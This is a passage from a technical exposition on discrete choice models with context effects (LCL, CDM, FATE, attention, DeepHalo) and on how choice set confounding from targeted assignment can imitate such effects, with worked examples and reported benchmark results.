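The increases are relative, so 15% means a rise from, say, 20% to 23%. The mean relative rank fell by 24% on Bitcoin-OTC, one of the largest improvements, and by 6% on Facebook wall posts. At the 0.001 level, the LCL predicted significantly better than the conditional logit on nine of the thirteen networks, but on only two of the seven general datasets, Expedia and alternative-fuel cars. On the sushi dataset, where each person saw ten randomly chosen kinds, the LCL fit the data better but did not predict choices better.

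The tests also assume that the recorded choices are independent of one another. In a network, the same user may make dozens of choices, and each new contact changes the options for other users. Tomlinson and Benson therefore advise caution when interpreting the test statistics.

#### Context effects or different tastes

The conditional logit gives everyone the same weights, so part of the LCL's advantage could come from differences between people. Tomlinson and Benson also fitted a mixed logit, which allows for such differences. On the networks, it had six types of people, each with fixed weights, and 41 free parameters to the LCL's 42. It fitted better than the LCL on six of the thirteen networks and worse on the other seven. On MathOverflow, the LCL had a much higher log-likelihood than the conditional logit, but the mixed logit's improvement was almost three times as large.

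The LCL fitted all seven general datasets better than the mixed logit, but it did not always do better on mean relative rank. On the Expedia data, the mixed logit reduced mean relative rank by 17%, while the LCL reduced it by only 1.5%.

The DLCL allows for both context effects and different types of people. It fitted significantly better than the mixed logit on all thirteen networks and on three of the general datasets, all among the four listed for the LCL. So differences between a few types of people do not explain everything the context terms capture. But like any mixture with fixed shares, the mixed logit cannot represent a website that shows different options to different types. Tomlinson and Benson warn that the Expedia results may reflect this kind of targeting, and Tomlinson and colleagues later derived context models from choice set confounding alone.

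The DLCL's advantage over a logit may also come from the limits of linear utility. Zhang and colleagues compared several models on 81,086 trips in London, where people could walk, cycle, drive or take public transport. A logit gave the actual choice a typical probability of 42%, and the DLCL raised this to 50%. But RUMnet, a neural network whose value for each option does not depend on the others, reached 51%. On these data, a more flexible utility without context effects improved on the logit as much as the DLCL did. On Expedia, the DLCL did slightly better than RUMnet.

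### Compromise and other effects the models miss

The LCL cannot represent the compromise effect, because that effect depends on an option's position relative to the others, while the LCL uses only the average of the options' features. In both weight and price, bike B lies exactly halfway between bike A and the 11 kg bike. Within a given choice set, utility is linear in the features, so B's utility is also exactly halfway between theirs. B can therefore never be the most popular of the three, whatever the values of the parameters $\theta$ and $A$, and the model cannot produce a split of 30%, 45% and 25%.

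The LCL can produce an attraction effect, but only one that grows steadily as the decoy moves further away. If lowering a decoy beer's quality rating from 45 to 40 changes the log odds between two other beers by some amount, lowering it from 45 to 35 must double that change. Huber and colleagues found no such growth in their experiment.

The CDM can fit the 30%, 45% and 25% split, as it can fit any split among three options. But it represents the split as pairwise effects between those particular bikes, so it learns nothing about middle options in general. Zhang and colleagues describe compromise as a joint effect of two extreme options on the one between them, and the CDM leaves out such three-way effects.

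The omission matters once a fourth bike is available. Suppose a shop offers B and the 11 kg bike. Adding either A or a 5 kg bike for $2,800 would put B in the middle. If each addition alone doubles the odds of choosing B over the 11 kg bike, the CDM predicts that adding both will quadruple them. But after the first addition, B is already between a lighter and a heavier bike, so the second does not make it any more of a compromise.

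## Neural networks that take the whole choice set as input

The CDM adds up pairwise influences, and the LCL uses only the average features of the choice set. Neural networks can represent more complicated effects if they receive the features of every option at once. Researchers have proposed several designs since 2018, which differ mainly in how each option's value depends on the others.

### Making the order of the options irrelevant

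A network receives a choice set as a table with one row of features per option. The set has no natural order, so three bikes can be listed in six ways, and ten bikes in more than 3.6 million. An ordinary network has different weights for different rows, so it may change its prediction when the same bikes appear in another order. It would need a lot of data to learn to ignore the order.

Designers avoid this by building networks in which reordering the rows reorders the predicted probabilities and changes nothing else. The name of this property is permutation equivariance. If $X$ is the table, $f(X)$ is the column of choice probabilities and $\Pi$ is any reordering of the rows, then

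$$f(\Pi X) = \Pi f(X) .$$

A network has this property if it applies the same functions to every option and combines information across options only through operations that ignore order, such as sums and averages. Such a network can also handle choice sets of any size, because sums and averages can be taken over any number of options.

The order of options sometimes affects what people choose, for instance when a hotel appears at the top of a search page. *Transformer Choice Net* (Wang, Li and Talluri, 2023) suggests adding each option's position to its features in such cases.

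### Set-dependent aggregation

Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2020), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, based their network on findings from psychology. It gives each option $x$ several scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_\ell(x)$, much as a shopper might judge bikes separately on weight and price. The value of $x$ in the choice set $C$ is

$$g(x \mid C) = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} w(C_i)\, \mu\big(f_i(x) - r(C_i)\big),$$

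where $C_i$ stands for all the options' scores on dimension $i$. The function $r$ sets a reference point for that dimension, $\mu$ makes losses count more than gains, and $w$ sets the importance of the dimension. Neural networks compute $r$ and $w$, so both can change with the choice set. If $w$ is always 1, $r$ is always 0 and $\mu$ leaves its input unchanged, the model is a logit.

The road bikes show how this can produce an attraction effect. Suppose the reference point is the average, losses count double, and a kilogram is worth $400. With only bikes A (7 kg, $2,000) and B (9 kg, $1,200) on offer, each is one unit (1 kg or $400) better than average on one dimension and one unit worse on the other, so both have a value of −1 and split the choices evenly. Adding the decoy (10 kg, $1,300) changes the averages to 8.67 kg and $1,500.

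| Bike | Weight against average | Price against average | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 kg lighter | $500 dearer | 1.67 − 2.50 = −0.83 | 27% |
| B | 0.33 kg heavier | $300 cheaper | −0.67 + 0.75 = 0.08 | 66% |
| Decoy | 1.33 kg heavier | $200 cheaper | −2.67 + 0.50 = −2.17 | 7% |

B's share rises from 50% to 66%, mainly because the heavy decoy makes B's own weight look close to normal.

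More scores allow more departures from IIA. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with $5k+1$ scores, the best model of this kind is at least as accurate as $k+1$ fixed-score models that each handle their own group of choice sets, if the groups meet certain conditions.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) tested a close variant on clicks from three websites. The table shows how often users clicked each model's top-ranked option. SVMRank gives every option a fixed score, like the conditional logit, but is trained differently.

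| Data | Conditional logit | SVMRank | Set-dependent aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amadeus flights | 38.4% | 40.3% | 45.4% |
| Expedia hotels | 30.1% | 31.3% | 31.5% |
| Outbrain news | 37.7% | 37.7% | 38.0% |

Only the flight data show a large gain. On the hotel data, SVMRank, which models no context effects, achieved most of the improvement over the conditional logit. The comparison did not include the CDM or the LCL. Rosenfeld and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the same process assigned the choice sets in the training and test data.

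### Evaluating pairs or averaging first

Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, described two other designs, which they had first proposed for rankings in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018). "First evaluate then aggregate", or FETA, evaluates an option beside each of the others and averages the results:

$$U(x, C) = U_0(x) + \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{y \in C \setminus x} U_1(x, y) .$$

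FETA uses neural networks to compute $U_0$ and $U_1$. $U_1(x,y)$ plays the same role as the pull of $y$ on $x$ in the CDM, but FETA computes it from features, so it can handle new options.

"First aggregate then evaluate", or FATE, turns every option into a vector $\phi(y)$, averages these vectors, and evaluates each option against the average:

$$U(x, C) = U\Big(x,\; \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y \in C} \phi(y)\Big) .$$

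The LCL is the special case in which $\phi$ leaves the features unchanged and $U(x, \bar{y}) = [\theta + A\bar{y}]^\top x$. With nonlinear functions, FATE can also represent joint effects of several options. It is faster than FETA, which evaluates 1,406 ordered pairs for 38 hotels, while FATE computes one average and performs 38 evaluations.

Pfannschmidt and colleagues compared FATE, FETA and RankNet on a task with ten handwritten digits, in which the model had to select every copy of the most frequent digit. FETA can count the copies of a digit by comparing pairs, but it cannot compare that count with those of other digits. FATE achieved an F1 score of 0.98 and FETA 0.81, where 1 means selecting exactly the right items. RankNet, which gives each item a fixed score, achieved 0.60, no better than selecting everything.

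The differences were much smaller on Expedia, where the task was to select every hotel a user clicked or booked. FATE scored 0.197, FETA 0.181 and RankNet 0.164. A linear model adapted from the logit scored 0.107, about the same as selecting every hotel, so RankNet is the more informative comparison. Pfannschmidt and colleagues concluded that their real datasets showed only limited context-dependence. They too split the Expedia data at random and did not test the CDM or LCL.

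### Attention

FATE compares every option with the same average. Attention, the mechanism behind large language models, gives each option its own weighted average of the choice set. In the network of Wang and colleagues, each option $i$ has three vectors that depend linearly on its features: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a content vector $h_i$. The context of option $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \in C} a_{ij}\, h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i^\top k_j}}{\sum_{m \in C} e^{q_i^\top k_m}} .$$

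The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. After training on bakery receipts, the network gave lemonade a high weight in the context of two cakes, perhaps because it was the only drink on offer. Further layers combine $z_i$ with the features of option $i$ to produce a utility, and the logit formula turns the utilities into probabilities.

Ko and Li (2023), in *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention*, describe their attention model as a low-rank generalisation of the Halo logit, a pairwise model like the CDM. Wang and colleagues prove that their network can represent any choice model over a finite set of options, but the network they construct in the proof has a separate term for each option in each choice set, so it is in effect a lookup table as large as the universal logit.

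Wang and colleagues tested their network on eight datasets of single choices, with five random splits of each. The table shows some of the results, converted into the typical probability that each model gave to the option that was chosen. The "no context" model is a neural network that scores each option separately.

| Data | No context | DLCL | FATE | Set-dependent aggregation | Transformer Choice Net |
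|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car survey | 20.6% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Sushi | 16.7% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Expedia | 9.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

The gains over the DLCL, the decomposed version of the LCL, are small. Attention also tied with set-dependent aggregation on four of the eight datasets.

When the options have no features, the "no context" model is a logit. On the San Francisco work trips, this logit reached 28% and the attention network 44% (the labels of the two San Francisco surveys appear to be swapped in the results). But Zhang and colleagues got 39% from a logit on the same survey, so much of the attention network's apparent gain probably comes from comparing it with a poorly fitted logit.

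### DeepHalo

Attention weights are hard to interpret as context effects. Each weight depends on every option in the choice set, so even one layer of attention mixes the effects of single options with those of larger groups. Zhang and colleagues designed DeepHalo to separate these effects.

They start by proving that any permutation-equivariant utility splits into contributions from groups of other options, as in the universal logit:

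$$u_j(C) = \sum_{T \subseteq C \setminus j} v_j(T), \qquad v_j(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, u_j(R \cup \{j\}) .$$

Here $v_j(T)$ depends on the features of $j$ and of the options in $T$, and its order is the number of options in $T$. For two other options, the formula becomes

$$v_j(\{k,l\}) = u_j(\{j,k,l\}) - u_j(\{j,k\}) - u_j(\{j,l\}) + u_j(\{j\}),$$

the joint effect of $k$ and $l$. The classic context effects correspond to terms of low order.

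| Effect | Example with the road bikes | Term | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | a decoy that B dominates helps B | $v_B(\{\text{decoy}\}) > 0$ | first |
| Similarity | a near-copy of A hurts A | $v_A(\{\text{copy}\}) < 0$ | first |
| Compromise | A and the 11 kg bike together help B | $v_B(\{A, \text{11 kg bike}\}) > 0$ | second |

#### How depth limits the order

DeepHalo first turns the features of each option into a vector $z_j^0$. Each layer $l$ then summarises the whole choice set in $H$ numbers and uses them to update the vector of every option:

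$$s_h^l = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{k \in C} w_h^l \cdot z_k^{l-1}, \qquad z_j^l - z_j^{l-1} = \frac{s_1^l\, \phi_1^l(z_j^0) + \dots + s_H^l\, \phi_H^l(z_j^0)}{H} .$$

Each $w_h^l$ is a vector of learned weights, and each $\phi_h^l$ is a small neural network. After $L$ layers, the utility is $u_j = \beta^\top z_j^L$, where $\beta$ is another vector of learned weights.

The initial vector $z_j^0$ depends only on option $j$. The summary in layer 1 is a sum of terms that each depend on one option, and the update multiplies it by a function of $j$ alone, so every term involves $j$ and at most one other option. Layer 2 sums these vectors and again multiplies by a function of $j$ alone, so its terms involve $j$ and at most two other options. Each further layer raises the limit by one. The argument works because $\phi$ receives the initial vector rather than the updated one, and because the summary enters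 only through multiplication.

The limit is exact only if the divisor $|C|$ is constant. If the divisor changes with the size of the choice set, adding an option rescales all the existing contributions, and even one layer produces small higher-order effects. The version for options without features, which is the CDM when it has one layer, avoids this problem because the divisor is part of the learned weights. A variant that squares the vectors between layers doubles the maximum order with each layer after the first, so five layers are enough for all interactions among 15 options.

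Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the higher-order effects from an ordinary network after training. On the San Francisco shopping trips, a DeepHalo limited to second order fitted the training data almost exactly as well as an unlimited one, giving the actual choice a typical probability of 21.6%. The ordinary network gave it 20.1% when they kept only effects up to second order, and matched DeepHalo only when they kept every order. Its low-order and high-order effects had partly cancelled each other out, so the low-order ones meant little by themselves.

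#### Reading off an effect

Choices reveal only differences in utility, so the individual terms $v_j(T)$ are not identifiable. An analyst can instead measure how the options in $T$ change the odds of $j$ against $k$:

$$\alpha_{jk}(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} \log \frac{P(j \mid R \cup \{j,k\})}{P(k \mid R \cup \{j,k\})} .$$

If $T$ contains one option, this is the change in the log odds when that option joins the pair. If $T$ contains two, this is the change from adding both, minus the changes from adding each alone. The analyst gets the probabilities by running the trained network on each choice set in the formula. If some of these sets never occurred in the data, the result depends on how well the network extrapolates.

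Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method on invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up each get 50% when they are the only options. Adding Pepsi, which gets 49%, cuts Coke's share to 1% and leaves 7-Up's at 50%. The log odds of Coke against 7-Up fall from 0 to −3.9, a strong first-order similarity effect. The network recovered this pattern after training on 2,000 simulated choices from each possible set.

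The joint effects of two drinks are all zero in these market shares, so a CDM could reproduce the shares too. Two equal-sized groups with fixed tastes, one that prefers colas and one that prefers lemon-lime drinks, could also reproduce them.

The compromise effect is harder to isolate. With only three bikes, the effect of the 11 kg bike on the odds of B against A combines first-order and second-order terms. A fourth bike, weighing 5 kg, allows a cleaner test. If the odds of B against the 11 kg bike double whether we add A, the 5 kg bike or both together, the log odds rise by 0.69 in each case. Subtracting the two separate effects from the combined one gives the interaction between the lighter bikes, 0.69 − 0.69 − 0.69 = −0.69. DeepHalo can represent this interaction with two layers, but the CDM has no term for it.

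### How much the networks gain

Zhang and colleagues compared the models on three datasets without features. The table gives typical probabilities on held-out data.

| Data | Logit | Mixed logit | CDM | FATE | Transformer Choice Net | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, work trips | 38.7% | 44.3% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| San Francisco, shopping trips | 17.8% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 20.7% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
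| Hotel rooms | 46.1% | 46.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 47.3% |

DeepHalo did best on all three, but it led the CDM by less than one percentage point. On the San Francisco surveys, the mixed logit alone achieved most of the improvement over the logit with fixed tastes.

The next table covers two datasets with features, averaged over five training runs. "No context" again means a network that scores each option separately.

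| Data | Conditional logit | No context | DLCL | FATE | Transformer Choice Net | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips | 42.2% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| Expedia | 7.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 7.9% | 8.0% |

A network without context effects achieves about three quarters of DeepHalo's gain over the conditional logit on the London data and about half on Expedia. DeepHalo ranked the booked hotel first in 24.4% of Expedia searches, compared with 23.1% for the DLCL and 22.1% for the conditional logit.

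In all these comparisons, the training and test data came from the same dataset, so the same process assigned the choice sets in both. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Consideration Circuits*, ran a harder test by splitting hotel searches by date. On Expedia, where the data changed more over time, every deep network baseline predicted later choices worse than a plain conditional logit. On Trivago, the best deep network did slightly better than their own model, which combines several small logits, but it had 74 times as many parameters. Splitting by date still does not test a new assignment process, because the same websites selected which hotels to show in both periods.

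### Why flexible models exploit any pattern

A model trained on choice sets and choices alone learns the choice probabilities for each set, averaged over the people who faced it:

$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_a \Pr(a \mid C)\, \Pr(i \mid a, C) .$$

This average can change from one choice set to another because people's preferences depend on the options, which changes $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$. It can also change because different people face different sets, which changes $\Pr(a \mid C)$. If $q$ is the model's prediction, its expected log-likelihood is

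$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(i \mid C)] = \mathbb{E}[\log P(i \mid C)] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid C)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid C)\big)\big],$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the true probabilities. Training reduces this divergence, and the formula contains nothing that separates the two causes. A logit can match only probabilities that satisfy IIA, whereas a flexible network can match almost any others, given enough data.

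In an experiment that shows the extent of this flexibility, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 15,504 choice sets its own random choice probabilities, so there was no psychological pattern to find. A five-layer DeepHalo with 500,000 parameters still reproduced the observed frequencies with a typical error of 0.014, compared with an average probability of 0.067.

On a hotel website, the pattern might come from the site's targeting. If the site shows cheap hotels mainly to guests who have booked cheap ones before, a low average price on the page is a sign that the guest has done so. FATE, attention and DeepHalo can all use this average to predict the booking better, even if every guest has fixed preferences. The improvement also appears on a random test split because the site targeted the test guests in the same way. If the site started showing hotels at random, the average price would no longer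 be related to the guest's past bookings, and the same networks would predict worse even though nobody's preferences had changed.

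## How choice set assignment can imitate context effects

Targeting on a hotel website is one source of what Tomlinson and colleagues call choice set confounding. This distortion arises when the choice sets people face are related to their preferences.

Choice sets can be assigned without an algorithm. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, mentions insurance brokers, who present the plans they expect a household to like, and shops, which stock what local customers buy. Ana's choice set had no car in it because she doesn't own one. The problem differs from limited attention, in which a shopper overlooks some of the products on offer. Here each person considers every option in their choice set, and the analyst knows what those options are.

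### Two conditions that rule it out

The data contain $\Pr(i \mid C)$, the share of people facing the choice set $C$ who chose option $i$. To find out whether context matters, an analyst needs a different number, the share who would choose $i$ if the whole population faced $C$. This population share is the average of $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$ over all choosers $a$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\Pr(i \mid C) = \sum_a \Pr(a)\, \frac{\Pr(C \mid a)}{\Pr(C)}\, \Pr(i \mid a, C) .$$

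The fraction is 1 for a chooser who faces $C$ as often as the average person and 2 for one who faces it twice as often. Without the fraction, the right-hand side would be the population share.

Tomlinson and colleagues show that the observed share equals the population share if at least one of two conditions holds:

- Choice sets do not depend on the chooser, so $\Pr(C \mid a) = \Pr(C)$ for everyone. The fraction is then always 1. Random assignment guarantees this.
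- Preferences do not depend on the chooser, so $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$ is the same for everyone. It then moves outside the sum, and the remaining terms add up to 1.

The second condition allows context effects, as long as everyone has the same ones. If both conditions fail, the two shares can differ but don't have to. The gap between them is the covariance, across choosers, of the fraction and $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$. For example, a website that varied its pages by the last digit of the account number would show different people different hotels, but the two shares would still be equal because the digit is unrelated to taste.

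Seshadri and colleagues defined the CDM for a single individual who faces randomly drawn choice sets, a setting that satisfies both conditions. They then fitted it to travel surveys of many people with different options, where neither condition is guaranteed. Wang argues that much of the theory of random choice also compares choices from different sets as though a hidden randomised trial had assigned the sets.

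### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which people choose a pet. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog three times in four. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat three times in four. Nobody chooses a fish, and offering one does not change anyone's preference between cats and dogs.

Cat people see only a cat and a dog three quarters of the time, and a cat, a dog and a fish one quarter of the time. For dog people, these proportions are reversed. The table shows the results for 320 people.

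| | Cat and dog on offer | Cat, dog and fish on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people (80) | 60, of whom 15 choose a dog | 20, of whom 5 choose a dog |
| Dog people (240) | 60, of whom 45 choose a dog | 180, of whom 135 choose a dog |
| Everyone (320) | 120, of whom 60 choose a dog | 200, of whom 140 choose a dog |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone is a cat person is

$$\frac{\frac14 \cdot \frac34}{\frac14 \cdot \frac34 + \frac34 \cdot \frac14} = \frac12 \text{ without a fish, and } \frac{\frac14 \cdot \frac14}{\frac14 \cdot \frac14 + \frac34 \cdot \frac34} = \frac1{10} \text{ with one.}$$

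The observed shares choosing a dog are therefore

$$\Pr(\text{dog} \mid \text{no fish}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac12, \qquad \Pr(\text{dog} \mid \text{fish}) = \tfrac1{10} \cdot \tfrac14 + \tfrac9{10} \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac7{10} .$$

If the whole population faced either set, the share would be $\frac14 \cdot \frac14 + \frac34 \cdot \frac34 = \frac58$, with or without a fish.

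An analyst who has only the choice sets and the choices sees the dog's share rise from 50% to 70% when a fish is on offer. This violates regularity and looks like a strong attraction effect, with the fish as an unwanted decoy, even though nobody's preferences changed. A mixed logit cannot violate regularity if the same mix of people faces both sets, but here cat people make up half of one group and a tenth of the other.

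The usual model comparisons would also point to a context effect. On these 320 choices, a likelihood-ratio test of constant odds between dogs and cats gives a statistic of 12.7, far above the 5% critical value. Adding a mixed logit to the comparison does not help, because it must satisfy regularity. Since nobody chooses the fish, its best fit gives the dog a 62.5% share in each set, however many types it has. A context model would fit better, even though differences in taste and the way people came to face different sets together explain the data completely.

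### Any pattern of choices

The fish example illustrates a general result. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people with fixed preferences can produce any pattern of choice probabilities if their choice sets may depend on who they are.

The proof is short. Take any probabilities $P(i \mid C)$, one list for each choice set. For each set $C$, invent a type of chooser who faces only $C$ and whose fixed utility for each option in it is $\log P(i \mid C)$. The logit formula then gives

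$$\frac{e^{\log P(i \mid C)}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{\log P(j \mid C)}} = \frac{P(i \mid C)}{\sum_{j \in C} P(j \mid C)} = P(i \mid C) .$$

An option with a probability of zero needs a utility of minus infinity, which a very low utility can approximate. This type's utilities for options outside $C$ can be anything, because the type is never offered them. The data for each set come only from its own type, so they match the chosen probabilities exactly.

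This construction is extreme. With 20 options there are 1,048,555 sets of two or more, so it may need over a million types of people, each seeing only one set. In real data, people of the same type usually see many sets.

Wang proves a version without noise, in which each person has a strict ranking and always takes the best option available. For each combination of a choice set and a chosen option, Wang constructs a group of people who face that set and rank that option first. The group's share of the population equals the frequency of the combination in the data.

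Wang's construction needs far fewer types. The groups who choose a dog can all have the same ranking, whichever set they face, so one type per option is enough, or 20 types for 20 options.

In the pet example, it gives 200 people who always choose a dog and 120 who always choose a cat. Suppose the dog lovers see a fish 70% of the time and the cat lovers 50% of the time. Then 60 people of each type choose without a fish in the set, while 140 dog lovers and 60 cat lovers choose with one. The dog's share is again 50% without a fish and 70% with one, so a modest difference in what the two groups see produces a regularity violation of 20 percentage points.

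In general, though, the construction requires every set a person faces to contain their favourite option. A recommender would need perfect knowledge of its users to achieve this. The theorem proves that assignment could explain any dataset, but a particular explanation may still be implausible.

#### How large the distortion can be

The fraction $\Pr(C \mid a)/\Pr(C)$ limits the distortion. If nobody faces a set more than twice as often as the average person, no option's observed share can be more than twice its population share. Wang also shows that when people follow strict rankings, the ratio of an option's observed share to its population share exactly equals the rate at which people who would choose that option face the set, divided by the rate for everyone.

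Among the 320 people, 37.5% face the set without a fish, but only 30% of the dog lovers do. The ratio of 30% to 37.5% is 0.8, and multiplying the dog lovers' 62.5% share of the population by 0.8 gives the observed 50%. Stronger targeting can cause a much larger distortion. In Wang's example of a food-delivery app, a restaurant's share rises from 10% to 90% when a third restaurant that nobody orders from appears on the page.

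Wang concludes that tests of IIA or regularity on observational data always test two assumptions together, that preferences are stable and that the assignment of choice sets is unrelated to them. A violation cannot show which assumption is false. The data still contain some information about preferences, because the frequency of each set limits how the whole population could choose. Wang calculates these limits.

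### A cycle made by assignment

Assignment can also produce cycles in choices between pairs. Suppose 1,000 renters each choose among three flats according to a fixed personal ranking. A letting site mostly shows each renter pairs that are adjacent in their ranking, perhaps because it picks flats that suit them about equally well. Each renter sees their first and second choices 45% of the time, their second and third choices 45% of the time, and their first and third choices 10% of the time.

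| Ranking | Renters | See A and B | See B and C | See A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 600 | 270 | 270 | 60 |
| B-C-A | 200 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| C-A-B | 200 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Most frequent choice | | A, 360 of 380 (95%) | B, 360 of 380 (95%) | C, 180 of 240 (75%) |

The site's records show that renters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all 1,000 renters had seen all three pairs, 80% would have chosen A over B, 80% B over C, and 60% A over C. These majorities are consistent with the ranking A, B, C. The cycle appears because most of the people who prefer A to C never see that pair.

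The three majorities add up to 265%, above the 200% maximum for a mix of fixed rankings when everyone faces the same pairs. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) recounts Block and Marschak's 1960 proof that random utility models can produce exactly the pairwise probabilities that mixtures of rankings can, so the same limit applies to every random utility model. An analyst who assumed that the same population had faced every pair would reject all random utility models, even though every renter has a fixed ranking.

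The salient feature model, by contrast, would fit all three percentages perfectly. With the flats' earlier scores and one feature per pair, the weights would be about 1.45 for size, 1.45 for location and 0.55 for affordability. The model would attribute the 75% who chose C over A to the large difference in affordability. It would then predict that 75% of a random sample of renters would also choose C, when only 40% would.

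### The CDM as a guess about the chooser

Context models are vulnerable to confounding. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the CDM's formula even follows from a model with no context effects, if the choice set substitutes for missing facts about the chooser.

The starting point is the multinomial logit, in which option $i$ has the utility $u_i + x_a^\top \gamma_i$, where $x_a$ contains the chooser's covariates. Suppose a travel survey did not record who owns a car. The choice sets still contain a clue, since people who can drive to work probably own one. The analyst can therefore replace $x_a$ with a list of zeros and ones that has an entry of 1 for every option in the choice set. The utility becomes

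$$u_i + \sum_{j \in C} \gamma_{ij} = (u_i + \gamma_{ii}) + \sum_{j \in C \setminus i} \gamma_{ij} .$$

The term in brackets is a fixed value for option $i$, because someone can choose $i$ only from sets that contain it. The rest is a sum of contributions from the other options. This is the CDM before its redundant intrinsic values are removed, and the pull of $j$ on $i$ is $p_{ij} = \gamma_{ij} - (u_j + \gamma_{jj})$.

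The two models have the same formula, but $\gamma_{ij}$ means something different in each. In the CDM it is the amount by which the presence of $j$ makes $i$ more attractive, while in the multinomial logit it is the amount by which people who tend to be offered $j$ like $i$ more than other people do. In the pets example, the CDM interpretation is that the fish adds 0.85 to the dog's utility relative to the cat's, which multiplies the odds of choosing the dog over the cat by 7/3. Both interpretations give every recorded choice the same probability, so it is impossible to tell which is right from this kind of data, however much is collected.

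If the survey had recorded who was a dog person, a multinomial logit could use this directly. Being a dog person would add 2.2 to the dog's utility relative to the cat's, and having the fish in the choice set would add nothing.

The CDM assumes that effects on the odds multiply, which is doubtful for near-identical decoys. The assumption is easier to justify under the second interpretation, because the effects of separate clues about a person do multiply. Suppose the pet shop decides separately whether to offer a fish and whether to offer a rabbit, showing each to 70% of dog lovers and 50% of cat lovers, and nobody chooses either animal. Compared with a page that has neither, a fish multiplies the odds that the customer is a dog lover by 7/3, and adding a rabbit multiplies them by 7/3 again. The CDM would fit these choices exactly, so a good fit does not imply that the options influence people.

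### The LCL and a recommender that knows its users

Tomlinson and colleagues also argue that a recommender that shows people what they like produces almost the same behaviour as the LCL, whose weights shift with the average features of the choice set.

Suppose hotels differ in a single feature $y$, the liveliness of the neighbourhood, with zero as the average. Each guest gives this feature a fixed weight $w$, which is positive if the guest wants nightlife and negative if the guest wants quiet. Across guests, $w$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The website has a rough idea of each guest's taste and shows $k$ hotels whose values of $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance 1. The guest chooses by a logit with utilities $w y_i$, so the utility of a hotel doesn't depend on which other hotels are shown.

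The analyst sees the page but not $w$. Bayes' rule multiplies the distribution of tastes by the probability of each hotel's score:

$$p(w \mid y_1, \dots, y_k) \propto e^{-w^2/2} \prod_{j=1}^{k} e^{-(y_j - w)^2/2} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{k+1}{2}\left(w - \frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar y\right)^2\right) .$$

The expected weight of a guest who sees this page is therefore $\frac{k}{k+1}\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average liveliness of the hotels. With four hotels, it is $0.8\,\bar y$. Using the expected weight in place of the unknown one gives hotel $i$ the utility

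$$0.8\, \bar y\, y_i ,$$

which is an LCL with a basic weight of 0 and a context coefficient $A$ of 0.8. An analyst would conclude that guests care more about liveliness when the hotels on the page are lively. In fact, no guest's weight depends on the page at all.

The table applies this to a page with four hotels that score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so the LCL uses a weight of 0.8.

| Liveliness of the hotel | LCL prediction | Guests who see this page because of targeting | All guests, if everyone saw this page |
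|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 11% | 29% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% | 29% |

The LCL is almost exactly right about the guests the website chose for this page. Its small error comes from treating them all as having the expected weight, when their weights still vary around it with a variance of 0.2. The model is badly wrong about the whole population, where the quietest hotel would be as popular as the liveliest because as many guests want quiet as want nightlife.

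The coefficient depends on how much one can infer about the guest's taste from the page. With ten hotels instead of four, it rises to 0.91. If the website had less information about its guests, and the scores varied around their tastes with a variance of 4, it would be 0.5 for four hotels. If the hotels were unrelated to taste, it would be zero. The LCL has a single coefficient for sets of all sizes, so the approximation works best when every page has about the same number of options.

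The basic weight is also distorted. If the average guest gave liveliness a weight of 1, the expected weight with four hotels would be $0.2 + 0.8\,\bar y$. An analyst who read the basic weight of 0.2 as the average preference would underestimate that preference by a factor of five.

This kind of targeting produces positive entries on the diagonal of $A$, which are also consistent with the attraction effect. Tomlinson and Benson found large positive diagonal entries for trucks, vans and station wagons in the survey of alternative-fuel cars. They then discovered that the survey had offered people vehicles similar to the ones they already planned to buy.

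### Why held-out data cannot reveal the error

Testing a model on held-out choices can show whether it has memorised noise, but it can't detect confounding, because tastes and choice sets are related in the same way in every part of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, held out a tenth of the San Francisco records.

The pet example shows how this can favour the wrong explanation. One model predicts a dog share of 62.5% in both sets, which is correct for the population. The other includes a context effect and predicts a dog share of 50% without a fish and 70% with one. The table gives the typical probability each model would give to the actual choices in a large test set, under three ways of assigning the choice sets.

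| Who sees a fish | Constant share | Context effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dog people, as in the training data | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Half of each group, by coin toss | 51.6% | 50.5% |
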